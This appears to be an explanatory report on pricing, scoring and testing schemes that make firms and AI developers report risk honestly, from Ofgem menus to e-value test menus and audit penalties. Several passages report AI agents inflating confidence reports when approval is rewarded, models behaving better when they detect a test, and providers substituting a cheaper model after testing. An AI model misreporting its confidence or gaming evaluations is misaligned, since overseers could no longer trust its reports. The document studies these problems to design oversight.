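With these numbers, the manager sets a target that the factory has a one-third chance of missing. As with precommitment, the regulator chooses the probability through the prices it sets, and the firm supplies the corresponding number. Planners who wanted safer targets could raise γ to 240, which would reduce the chance of a shortfall to 10%.

The calculation covers only one year, though. If the planners suggest a higher target next year because the factory did well this year, the manager has a reason to hide its capacity again. In the example, producing and declaring one more unit earns 60 roubles now, but it costs 3 × ½ × 60 = 90 roubles later if it raises the suggested target by half a unit in each of the next three years. This is the ratchet effect, which Laffont and Tirole also found in their contracts and Weitzman analysed in a separate 1980 paper. The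 planners could avoid it by fixing the suggested targets several years in advance, but they would then have to keep targets that turned out to be too easy.

### A menu for Britain's electricity networks

Britain's local electricity networks are monopolies, so the energy regulator, Ofgem, limits what they can charge. To set the limit, it has to estimate how much they need to invest. Companies had an incentive to forecast high costs, because they could then win a generous allowance and keep part of whatever they didn't spend. In its 2004 price settlement, Ofgem responded with a menu of options based on the ratio of each company's forecast to an estimate by Ofgem's consultants. Three of the options follow, with the consultants' estimate set at 100.

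| Company's forecast | Spending allowance | Company's share of savings or overspending | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | +2.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | +0.6 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 |

A company that forecasts 100 and spends 100 receives 40% of the five units it saved plus a payment of 2.5, or 4.5 in total. The next table gives the result for each combination of forecast and spending.

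| | Forecasts 100 | Forecasts 120 | Forecasts 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 100 | **4.5** | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Spends 120 | −3.5 | **−2.4** | −3.4 |
| Spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | **−7.4** |

In every row, a company does best if its forecast was accurate. It can still earn more by cutting costs, since whatever it forecast, it does better in the top row than in the bottom one. Ofgem also kept control of most of the allowance, because the allowance rises by only a quarter of any increase in the forecast.

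The menu discourages companies from exaggerating their forecasts, but it doesn't stop them from trying to inflate the consultants' estimate. A company that expects to spend 110 and forecasts that honestly receives about 0.7 under the full menu. If it had persuaded the consultants to raise their estimate from 100 to 110, the same forecast would match theirs and it would receive about 5.0. Consultants rely partly on information from the companies, so part of the incentive to exaggerate moves from the forecast to the earlier discussions with consultants. A company can also spend less by postponing work, which looks like efficiency until the equipment fails, so the regulator has to check what the company built as well as what it spent.

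Ofgem used versions of the menu for more than a decade, then dropped it for the price controls that began in 2021. In its place, Ofgem directly rewarded or penalised companies for the quality of their business plans, and let them keep a larger share of savings where it was more confident in its own cost estimates. During the 2010s, network companies had generally spent less than their allowances and earned high returns. A company that pads its forecast and one that finds real savings both spend less than predicted, so the underspending doesn't prove that the menu failed. But it gives little reason to hope that a menu can make up for a poor estimate by the regulator.

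### What an AI developer could declare

These schemes all depend on a loss or a result that somebody can observe. Even for banks, the Board asked whether trading profits were transparent enough for supervisors to tell when a bank had breached its limit, since banks value some of their own assets. An AI developer has more discretion, because it often decides what counts as an incident and how hard to look for one. Somebody other than the developer should therefore count the incidents. In the refund example, the online shops can do it, because they know which refunds they shouldn't have paid.

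The refund company could declare a monthly limit on damage and place that amount in a deposit controlled by its customers. If tying up the money costs 0.5% a month and the company pays a penalty of €0.10 for each euro of damage above the limit, the monthly cost of depositing a euro is 5% of the penalty. With damage of up to €100,000 a month, as in the pinball example, the company again does best by declaring €95,000.

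The customers can take the penalty out of the deposit, so they needn't worry about whether the company is solvent. But they do need to set a minimum deposit, because a company that declared a limit of zero would deposit nothing and could owe up to €10,000 that might be impossible to collect. A minimum of €10,000 would cover the largest possible penalty, but the customers would have to secure compensation for the damage itself separately.

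Monthly periods also give customers a useful record. A company with an honest 5% limit should breach it about once every 20 months, so three breaches in half a year would be a strong sign that the limit is too low or that the agent has changed. With a 1% limit, customers would wait more than eight years on average for the first breach. When AI products change every few months, customers learn more from a limit that developers sometimes exceed than from one they almost never reach.

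None of this would work for a catastrophe. A developer with a 0.5% chance of causing a billion-euro accident is in the same position as the second bank in Kobayakawa's problem, and would declare a limit of zero if the prices were set for a 1% chance of a breach. Raising the penalty would change the declaration only if the developer could pay it. Daripa and Varotto's penalty is more promising for large developers, because it takes away freedom instead of money. A developer that exceeded its own declared number of serious incidents could lose the right to set its limits for the next two years and have to follow the regulator's. This penalty would matter only if the developer survived the incident, so the declared number should cover smaller failures.

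## Does honest reporting survive when the report also decides release?

The bank and energy schemes used a firm's declaration to set what it paid or received, and the firm could stay in business whatever it declared. If a regulator also uses a developer's risk forecast to decide whether the developer may release its system, the developer gains from both accuracy and approval, and approval is usually worth far more. If approval is worth €10 million and requires a reported risk of 1% or less, a developer that believes its risk is 5% will report 1%, because the false report costs it only €1,600 under the scoring in the earlier Brier example.

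### Charging for the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proves that a payment keeps the forecaster honest only if it equals a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If a booking is worth €500 to the forecaster, the mayor deducts €500 whenever she books the hall. A regulator could likewise charge a developer €10 million for an approval worth €10 million. The developer would then have no stake in the decision, and under a proper score it would do best by reporting honestly.

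Such a developer might prefer not to report at all, so the regulator may have to make reporting compulsory or pay for it. The regulator must also know what approval is worth. If it knows the value of each decision to within a range of €2 million, Boutilier shows that the developer can gain at most €4 million by lying, or €2 million if the regulator always uses the same point in the range, such as the bottom. The developer is most tempted to lie near the borderline between two decisions, where a wrong decision costs the regulator least.

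Refusing approval also makes the forecast impossible to score, because nobody learns how an unreleased system would have performed. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a decision-maker always picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best strategy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that restoring this incentive requires the decision-maker to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. A regulator using this method might release 1% of the systems it had judged unsafe and multiply their scores by 100, which would be unacceptable for dangerous systems.

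Random approval wouldn't remove the developer's interest in the outcome either. Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which action the decision-maker takes. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* points out that their remedy is unavailable when the reporter values approval for its own sake.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests a more practical way to get the evidence, by scoring forecasts of something that can be observed whatever the decision. A developer could forecast its system's failure rate in a sealed test that an outside laboratory runs on every applicant's system. The regulator could then refuse unsafe systems without exception, though it would learn about real-world safety only as far as the test predicts it.

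### Setting the bar above the standard

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that honest reporting fails if the regulator can't charge for approval and can only choose how approval depends on the report. They also show that the regulator can still approve exactly the right systems.

In their model, *p* is the true chance of success, here the chance that a system gets through its first year without a serious incident. The developer knows *p* and reports *r*. The approval rule *q*(*r*) gives the probability of approval after each report, and the developer chooses *r* to maximise

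γ*q*(*r*) − β*D*(*p*, *r*).

Approval is worth γ, and β sets the size of the accuracy payments. *D*(*p*, *r*) is the expected loss from misreporting under the chosen proper score. For the Brier score, it equals (*r* − *p*)².

The regulator wants to approve every system above some standard *p*_min and none below it. If a successful release brings the public €100 million, a failed one costs €400 million, and a refusal brings nothing, the standard is 400/(100 + 400) = 0.8.

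The simplest approval rule would be affine, meaning its graph is a straight line over the whole range of reports. Take *q*(*r*) = *r*, so that a report of 80% brings an 80% chance of approval, and let γ/β be 0.01. Under the Brier score, every developer adds γ/2β, or half a percentage point, to its true figure, except at the very top of the range. The regulator could subtract this amount, but it would still approve a 79% system with probability 79.5% and an 81% system with probability 81.5%, when it wants to refuse the first and approve the second. An affine rule that never approved systems below 80% would have to be zero everywhere, so it would approve nothing. To refuse systems below 80% and approve those above it, the regulator therefore needs a rule that bends or jumps, which gives some developers near the bend or jump an incentive to exaggerate.

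The exaggeration is predictable, however, because it has a price. A developer will raise its report to the bar only if the expected accuracy loss is smaller than the value of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore set the bar at a "reserve" report *r*₀, where a developer exactly at the standard would gain nothing by exaggerating:

*D*(*p*_min, *r*₀) = γ/β.

With the Brier score, a standard of 0.8 and γ/β = 0.01, this becomes (*r*₀ − 0.8)² = 0.01, so the bar is 0.9. If approval is worth €10 million, β is €1 billion, and developers face these choices:

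| True chance of success | Expected cost of reporting 90% instead of the truth | Best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | €22.5 million | 75% | Refused |
| 79% | €12.1 million | 79% | Refused |
| 80% | €10 million | 80% or 90% | Indifferent |
| 85% | €2.5 million | 90% | Approved |
| 95% | (no need to exaggerate) | 95% | Approved |

Developers whose true chance is above 80% get approval, and those below would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. If the regulator had simply set the bar at 80%, developers with a true chance as low as 70% would have exaggerated to get approval.

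The regulator can do this calculation without knowing how many developers are safe, but the result depends on which score is used. Under the logarithmic score with the same γ/β, the bar for an 80% standard would be about 85.2%.

The published numbers become less accurate, though, because every developer between 80% and 90% reports 90%. A customer who believes that report may face twice the risk it states. Lovén and Tarkoma accept this when the report is used only to decide approval, but not when others rely on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium. Safety disclosures usually have such readers. A regulator using this scheme should probably publish its decision as meaning "at least 80%" and leave out the developer's figure.

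### How steep the approval rule must be

A regulator may dislike refusing a report of 89.9% and approving one of 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the probability of approval can instead rise gradually, provided that it rises steeply enough and reaches 100% at the reserve report. They call the smallest workable limit on steepness the critical slope. For the Brier score it is 2/(*r*₀ − *p*_min), which here is 2/0.1 = 20, so each extra percentage point in the report has to add 20 percentage points to the chance of approval. A straight line from 0% at a report of 85% to 100% at a report of 90% just meets the requirement.

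A line that starts at 80% is half as steep, and it makes mistakes on both sides of the standard:

| True chance of success | Chance of approval, line from 85% to 90% | Chance of approval, line from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 78% | 0% | 30% |
| 79% | 0% | 40% |
| 81% | 100% | 60% |
| 83% | 100% | 80% |
| 85% | 100% | 100% |

Under the gentler line, a developer at 78% can report 83% and get a 30% chance of approval for a small loss of accuracy. A developer at 81% reports 86% and no higher, because it would lose more from the last few points than it would gain.

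The approval rule must also have a corner at the reserve report. If it levelled off smoothly, developers could stop just short of the bar, losing almost no chance of approval while noticeably reducing their penalty for inaccuracy. This matters little in practice, because the regulator can make the rounding as slight as it likes. A small shortfall in steepness also does little harm, because the loss grows roughly with the cube of the shortfall. But an official who treats the forecast as one consideration among many is probably using a very gentle slope, and would approve some systems below the standard and refuse some above it.

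### What a strict standard costs

The reserve can't be higher than 100%. The accuracy payments must therefore be large enough that a developer at the standard wouldn't profit by claiming certainty, which for the Brier score means

γ/β ≤ (1 − *p*_min)².

Lovén and Tarkoma don't work out what this implies for strict safety standards, but it follows directly from their condition. If approval is worth €10 million, the smallest accuracy stake β is:

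| Approve above | Stake as a multiple of the value of approval | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | €250 million |
| 90% | 100 | €1 billion |
| 99% | 10,000 | €100 billion |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | €10 trillion |

A developer that reported 100% and then had an incident would owe the whole stake. At 99.9%, that stake is more than twice Germany's annual output, while the decision it protects is worth €10 million to the developer. The Brier score requires such a large stake because the squared difference between 99.9% and 100% is one millionth.

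At the smallest workable stake for a 99.9% standard, the probability of approval must also rise from zero to one between reports of 99.95% and 100%. No realistic test programme could distinguish systems at those two levels, and a larger stake would narrow the range further.

The logarithmic score has no such limit, because a false claim of certainty carries an infinite expected penalty. With a stake of only €1 billion and a 99.9% standard, the reserve would be about 99.9999983%, and an incident after that report would cost the developer about €18 billion. If the regulator capped the penalty by setting a minimum risk forecast of 0.1%, a developer just below the standard could give the highest permitted report at almost no cost, and the screening would fail.

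Any other proper score would also need large penalties at this standard. A developer just below 99.9% has an incident in about one release in a thousand, and exaggerating never worsens its score in the other 999. To offset a €10 million gain, exaggerating must therefore cost at least €10 billion extra when an incident happens. A flat fine of €10 billion per incident would make release unprofitable below the same 99.9% standard without requiring a report. Either penalty works only on a developer that can pay it.

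The regulator can reduce the need for large penalties by making approval less valuable. When the stake β is too small for the standard *p*_min, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving only reports of 100%, and approving those with probability β(1 − *p*_min)²/γ under the Brier score, where γ is the value of approval to the developer. If approval is worth €10 million, an 80% standard and a €100 million stake give a probability of 40%. A limited release worth €4 million to the developer would have the same effect on its incentives, and seems easier to justify than a lottery. With a 99.9% standard and a €1 billion stake, however, the probability is one in 10,000.

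A fee for approval also helps. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a regulator that bases approval on the report can keep developers honest only by deducting the full value of approval, which is Boutilier's charge. They add that honest reports do not improve decisions where a reserve already works, and that an AI agent has no money to pay with. A company does, and even a partial fee reduces what it gains by exaggerating. In the 80% example, a fee of €8 million leaves a net prize of €2 million and lowers the bar from 90% to about 84.5%. At 99.9%, a fee of €9.9 million would cut the necessary Brier stake from €10 trillion to €100 billion. That stake is still enormous, but the regulator collects the fee before release, when the developer is still solvent.

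### The trilemma for AI agents

Lovén and Tarkoma also studied the same problem in AI agents that state their confidence before acting, such as a coding agent that says it is 92% sure of a change. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, written with three colleagues, proves that if such an agent can't do some tasks reliably, it can't always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence honestly and acting without human approval. It can do any two of these if a safer action is available when needed. It can ask permission for the hard tasks, exaggerate its confidence, or substitute an easier task that it can honestly expect to complete.

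The simpler model leaves out the last option, which also matters for releases. The refund company could honestly meet a high standard by limiting its agent to refunds below €100. Its product would be less useful, but a regulator might well prefer that to an exaggerated report about the full version.

An AI agent's reports can become less truthful without any intent to deceive. The paper shows that when training rewards both accuracy and approval, a common kind of gradual optimisation moves reports away from the truth under certain mathematical conditions. It also describes an experiment with 540 configurations, in which a language model generated several outputs and the one with the highest combined reward was selected. The results supported all five hypotheses, and the pattern held in two more families of open-weight models, although the method of calculation inflates the largest effects.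 This is fair evidence that the conflict between accuracy and approval affects AI systems as well as idealised reporters, but it doesn't measure how companies respond to regulators.

Checking an agent's record can reveal exaggeration, but the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size. By the paper's formula, detecting a ten-point exaggeration with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 600 outcomes, while detecting a one-point exaggeration takes about 60,000. An agent that handles refunds could produce either number fairly quickly, but a developer's major releases are too infrequent to do so.

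*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* offers two solutions. One is to bind the agent to honest reports and pass the hard tasks to a competent human or a better system, which assumes that someone can enforce the commitment. The other is to give the reporting to a separate critic that knows what the agent knows but gains nothing from approval. For a developer, the critic could be an outside forecaster with full access to the system, paid only for accuracy. But if the developer chooses the forecaster and can drop it after an unfavorable report, the forecaster has a stake in approval too.

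The two papers differ over which score to use. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* favours the Brier score, partly because earlier work suggested that other scores would lead to worse decisions under smooth approval rules. Lovén and Tarkoma rule out a general loss of that kind, since smooth rules can come arbitrarily close to perfect screening under every score in their analysis. The Brier score still has the modest advantage of needing a less steep slope. With a standard of 40% and a reserve of 70%, the logarithmic score needs a slope 11.6% steeper than the Brier score does.

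Lovén (2026), in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, proves that honest reporting is always best under a family of scoring rules when the score is the agent's only reward. The paper explicitly excludes other incentives, such as approval, so its result doesn't contradict the other two papers. It also measures how strongly the scores discourage one type of misreport. This deterrent meets the chosen safety margin when the scored outcome has two to four dimensions, meets it for only some rules in five dimensions, and fell short in every case sampled in six and seven. Honesty remains the best strategy in all of these cases, but Lovén doesn't test how strong an outside incentive would have to be to change that.

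### Where real releases differ from the model

The reserve works only if the regulator knows the ratio of γ to β. The regulator sets β, but the value of approval varies between developers and is usually private. Suppose the bar stays at 90% with a €1 billion stake. A developer for which approval is worth €40 million will exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points, so it can win approval with a true chance of only 70%. One for which approval is worth €2.5 million will exaggerate by at most five points, so it needs a true chance of at least 85%. The companies that gain most from release therefore face the lowest effective bar. A regulator could scale the stake to each company's expected revenue, but companies would then have a reason to understate that revenue.

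The model also assumes that the developer reports and pays its score whether or not it is approved. Under the €1 billion Brier stake, a developer with an 85% chance of success reports 90%, expects to pay €130 million and gets an approval worth €10 million, so it would rather not report. Paying every developer that reports a fixed €160 million would be enough to keep those at or above the standard willing to take part, but a firm whose system was certain to fail could then report 0% and keep the money.

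If refused developers paid no penalty because their systems never produced an outcome, only developers with a true chance of about 99% or more would find approval worth the expected penalty, even if the intended standard were 80%. Mandatory sealed tests of every applicant would solve this problem.

Finally, the model reduces everything the developer knows to one probability of one kind of success. A real system might be very unlikely to help with a biological weapon but fairly likely to leak customers' data. Lovén and Tarkoma note that with several dimensions the reserve becomes a boundary in a space of possible reports, and they claim their design results only for a single dimension. A regulator could set a separate bar for each risk, but a developer that must pass every bar gains nothing by exaggerating on one risk if it expects to fail on another, so the right bar for data leaks would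 depend on how the developer expects to do on biological weapons.

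## Can a test be priced so that unsafe developers do not apply?

A regulator can also charge developers a fee for taking a safety test, whether or not they pass. If the test is strict enough and the fee high enough, a developer that knows its system is unsafe will expect to lose money by applying. Statisticians call this approach principal-agent hypothesis testing, where the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. Most of the work so far uses drug approval as its example.

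### When a useless drug is worth testing

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. The trial gets 80% of working drugs approved, and 5% of useless ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million on the trial (0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5), so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial, although the test is the same. If twenty useless drugs were then tested for every one that works, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

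Let α be the chance that a useless product passes by luck, *C* the cost of entering the test and *R* the value of approval. The firm stays away if α*R* is less than *C*, or

α < *C*/*R*.

With *C* at $10 million and *R* at $1 billion, α must be below 1%. If approval were worth only $50 million, any α below 20% would keep useless drugs out, and the usual 5% level would reject more good drugs for no benefit.

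Bates and colleagues apply this to three simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with trial costs of $50 million. The table gives the expected profit from testing a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
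| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial with a significant result and one without. The table leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers that refuse to pay for doubtful drugs. It also assumes unusually cheap trials, because a bluffing company would want a small one. Firms partly choose *C*, and *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models firms that decide both whether to run a trial and how large to make it. An earlier analysis by the economist Tetenov found that an α of up to 15% would deter bluffing for an average drug. The danger is therefore mostly in the most profitable products, which may well include frontier AI models.

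### Letting the firm choose its own test

To set α, the regulator needs to know *R*, which the firm usually knows better. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by having the firm choose from a menu of payoff functions before the trial. Each function sets the firm's maximum profit for each possible result. The regulator accepts any function that would give a useless product an expected profit of at most *C*.

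A menu with two options shows how this works. Entry costs $10 million, and a good drug has a true effect of 2.5 standard errors. The last three rows give expected profit after the entry cost.

| | Strict test (α = 1%) | Lenient test (α = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest profit allowed after a pass | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Chance that a good drug passes | 57% | 80% |
| Useless drug, $1 billion market | $0 | $0 |
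| Good drug, $1 billion market | $559 million | $151 million |
| Good drug, $150 million market | $75 million | $111 million |

Passing the more lenient test earns a smaller licence. A company with a good drug prefers the lenient test if its market is worth less than about $280 million and the strict test otherwise, so the regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market. A company with a useless drug can at best break even, and a slightly higher entry cost would make it lose money on either test.

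Statisticians call payoffs of this kind e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a number, calculated from the test results, that is never negative and averages at most one if the null hypothesis is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the product is useless. An e-value works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against that hypothesis. If the product is useless, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the product works. In the example, a useless product has a 1% chance of earning 100 times the entry cost under the strict option and a 5% chance of earning 20 times the cost under the lenient option, so both averages are exactly one. A firm could also split its stake equally between the two options, which would allow a profit of $600 million for a result that passes the strict test and $100 million for one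 that passes only the lenient test.

Bates and colleagues prove that a menu deters every firm with a useless product if and only if each option is an e-value multiplied by the entry cost. They also prove that only these menus protect the regulator in the worst case, when it doesn't know how many applicants have useless products. If even one option is profitable for firms with useless products, the whole scheme can become harmful if enough of them apply. Among the safe menus, the one that includes every e-value attracts the most good firms. Each good firm then does best with an all-or-nothing test at α = *C*/*R*, which it calculates using its private knowledge of *R*.

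The guarantee still holds if firms dislike risk, although some firms with good products may also stay away. The requirement that is harder to meet is a legal limit on profits, which the FDA doesn't impose. Without one, every firm would choose the lenient test.

### Charging confident firms for leniency

Firms seldom know for certain whether their product works. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) assumes that each firm has only a private estimate of how likely its product is to work. A regulator that knew these estimates would set an easier test for the more promising products, because a pass by one of them is less likely to be a fluke. But if the regulator asked firms for their estimates, every firm would claim a high one to get the easier test.

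The regulator can find out by charging more for the easier test. Suppose approval is worth €100 million, a working product has an effect of two standard errors, and the regulator wants at most a tenth of approved products to be failures. It should then use an α of about 8% for products with a 50% chance of working and 1% for those with a 20% chance. If it charges €25 million for the 8% test and €8 million for the 1% test, firms expect these profits:

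| Firm's own estimate that its product works | 1% test, €8 million | 8% test, €25 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €11.1 million | €15.2 million |
| 20% | €0.2 million | −€4.1 million |
| 0% | −€7 million | −€17 million |

Each firm picks the test that suits its product, and a firm that is sure it will fail picks neither. Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator that controls the threshold, fee and reward can always price a menu this way, however many kinds of firm there are. Every such menu corresponds to a convex curve like those behind proper scoring rules, and the height of the curve is the firm's expected profit. The regulator can make the extra cost of offering a menu, rather than the same contract to everyone, as small as it likes.

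If the market fixes the reward, as in this example, the method works only for a limited range of α, up to about 16% when the effect is two standard errors. The regulator must also know how likely a working product is to pass. Shi and colleagues illustrate their results with calculations and did not test the method by selling licences to real firms.

### Tests that continue as evidence arrives

A firm that watches its results come in could stop the test at a lucky moment, making a useless product more likely to pass. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the menu to cover this case. They use an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one no matter when the firm stops. For contracts that pay once, at the end, they prove that only a payment equal to an e-process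 multiplied by the entry cost deters firms with useless products under every stopping strategy.

The regulator can also grant rewards in stages. A useless product has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching evidence level *a*, so a reward of *r* at that level is worth at most *r*/*a* on average to its developer. The regulator can offer any set of rewards whose *r*/*a* values add up to no more than the entry cost. If entry costs €10 million, it could offer a licence worth €20 million at level 10 and a further €800 million at level 100, because 20/10 + 800/100 = 10. An AI developer could use the first licence for a limited release while testing continued.

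The flexibility makes the contract harder for good firms to use, because they must decide how heavily to bet on each new result. In simulations, patient firms using simple fixed strategies earned at least 98% of the best possible amount. When firms strongly preferred early payment and most of the reward came at the last milestone, those using the simplest strategy earned only 63%. Useless products remain unprofitable in either case.

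### An auction for exceeding the threshold

A pass mark alone gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a prize. The regulator rejects every model below a minimum compliance score, then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the higher-scoring model in each pair a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Developers pay for their safety work whether or not they win, which makes this an all-pay auction.

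With only a minimum score, every developer that takes part spends just enough to reach it. With the premium, a developer's best spending is

*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀^*v* *F*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p* is the cost of reaching the minimum, *v* is what the premium is worth to the developer and *F*(*v*) is the share of rivals that value it at *v* or less. If these values are spread evenly between zero and €2 million, a developer that values the premium at €1 million spends €250,000 more than the minimum requires and wins half the time. One that values it at €2 million spends an extra €1 million.

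Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a minimum score alone. They calculated both figures from assumed distributions of what developers stand to gain. The auction also offers money, which a minimum score alone doesn't, so an ordinary subsidy would produce some of the extra participation.

Bornstein and colleagues assume in their model that more spending always buys more compliance. To support this, they trained image classifiers and found that raising an under-represented racial group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unfairness from 22.6 to 9.4. That is reasonable evidence for one kind of fairness, but a developer might improve its score on a dangerous-capability test more cheaply by training for the test than by making its model safer.

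The auction also assumes that the regulator can measure compliance accurately, so it doesn't deal with unsafe models that pass by luck. In a noisy test, the premium would make a lucky pass more valuable. If approval is worth €1 billion and entry costs €10 million, a €100 million premium lowers the largest α that still deters unsafe developers from 1% to 0.91%. Because the auction uses a single score, a model could also win by being very fair while barely resisting requests for help with weapons. A regulator that wanted to try the auction should set a separate minimum for each serious risk and let developers compete only above those minimums.

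### What would the trial be for an AI system?

The closest equivalent of a clinical trial is a sealed test by an outside laboratory. Suppose a system counts as unsafe if it complies with at least 1% of dangerous requests, approval is worth €1 billion, and the test costs the developer €1 million. A developer with an unsafe system would then lose money on average by applying if α, the chance that the system passes, is below 0.1%. The laboratory can keep α below that level by requiring 688 independent requests without a failure, because 0.99^688 is just under 0.001. If the test cost only €10,000, α would have to be below 0.001%, which takes 1,146 requests without a failure.

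A low entry cost matters less for AI than for drugs, at least for common failures. If the entry cost falls to a hundredth of its original level, the laboratory needs only two-thirds more requests, and each request costs far less than adding a patient to a drug trial. But a system that fails once in 10,000 requests would still pass the longer test 89% of the time. Ruling out very rare failures would take millions of requests without a failure, as it does when a developer reports an upper bound on the failure rate.

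Training to the test is a more serious problem, because α measures only the chance that an unsafe system passes by luck. Bates and colleagues assume that the firm can't secretly influence the result. But an AI developer might guess the kind of questions and train its model on similar ones, and a model might behave better when it detects a test. If this gave an unsafe system a 20% chance of passing, entry would have to cost €200 million to deter a developer for which approval is worth €1 billion. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help much, so the laboratory should work on new and varied questions before it tightens the threshold. It should also charge the full price for every attempt, since ten tries for one fee would raise an unsafe system's chance of passing almost tenfold.

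A developer could also pass the test with one model and then serve customers a cheaper one. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study this problem for customers who can leave at any time. Paying for each success can fail because a customer who leaves after the first success makes one payment whichever model was used, so the provider may prefer the cheap one. On a coding benchmark of 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, with Sonnet costing less than a third as much. Velasevic and colleagues propose paying a fixed sum only if the record, whenever the customer leaves, is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. In their calculations, a contract designed against one cheaper Claude model also deterred providers from substituting any other Claude model on the leaderboard, though this isn't guaranteed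 in general. The scheme needs customers with enough bargaining power to insist on it, which a regulator would have.

### Entry fees and small developers

Only costs that a developer avoids by not applying can deter it. By the time of the safety test, it has already paid to train the model, so the training cost doesn't count towards *C*, however high it was. If the test is cheap and the laboratory can't lower α any further, the regulator has to add a fee.

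A refundable deposit would deter unsafe developers at less cost to safe ones. Suppose approval is worth €1 billion, the test costs €1 million and an unsafe developer has a 1% chance of passing (α). To deter unsafe developers, a non-refundable fee would have to add at least €9 million to the cost of the test. A deposit of €9.1 million, returned after a pass, deters them equally well because they lose it 99% of the time. A safe developer with a 90% chance of passing would lose €0.9 million on average.

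A flat fee set high enough for the largest companies would shut out small ones. The menu is better because smaller licences can have lower entry costs. At an α of 1%, a licence that allows €50 million of profit needs an entry cost of only €500,000. Small developers would still have more trouble raising the money and surviving a failed test, so some with safe systems would stay out. The regulator could lend them the deposit, but only if they had to repay it after a failure.

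Profit is also a poor measure of how much harm an AI system can do. A developer that gives its model away might earn nothing from a release that reaches millions of people. A small licence should therefore limit who can use the system and for what, and the regulator would have to estimate what that limited access is worth to the developer. The regulator can't offer a small licence for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, because nobody can restrict access afterwards. None of these prices would deter a developer that is allowed to release without passing a test, and neither California nor New York requires developers to pass one first.

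## What can audits enforce when only some false reports are caught?

Developers run most safety tests themselves, so a regulator that relies on the results needs some protection against false reports. It can send an auditor, but the auditor will miss some of them, and the penalty has to make up for that. Suppose a false report would earn a developer $50 million and an auditor has a 10% chance of exposing it. If the penalty is *F* million dollars, the developer expects to gain 50 − 0.10*F* by lying, so the penalty must be at least $500 million. In general, if *G* is the gain from misreporting and *q* is the chance of detection, lying doesn't pay when

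*F* ≥ *G*/*q*.

The developer in this example keeps its $50 million even if the auditor catches it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must justify their proposals, uses a version in which getting caught also cancels the gain. The penalty must then be at least *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*, or $450 million. Cancelling the gain without adding a penalty isn't enough, because a developer that is caught would be no worse off than if it had reported honestly, so it would still have a reason to lie.

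The chance of detecting a lie is the chance that the auditor examines the report multiplied by the chance that the examination finds the lie. An auditor that examines one report in five, and finds half the lies in the reports it examines, has a 10% chance of exposing any given lie. Doubling either figure would halve the necessary penalty.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). With a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only lies worth up to $100,000. Even certain detection would deter only those worth up to $1 million. Deterring a company with more than $500 million in revenue would depend almost entirely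 on its fear of losing customers or facing lawsuits.

Better detection is usually preferable to a larger penalty, because a firm can't pay more than it owns and auditors make mistakes. If auditors wrongly accuse 1% of honest developers, a $500 million penalty costs the average honest developer $5 million. If auditors caught liars 50% of the time, the penalty could fall to $100 million, and that average cost would fall to $1 million.

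### Which declarations to check

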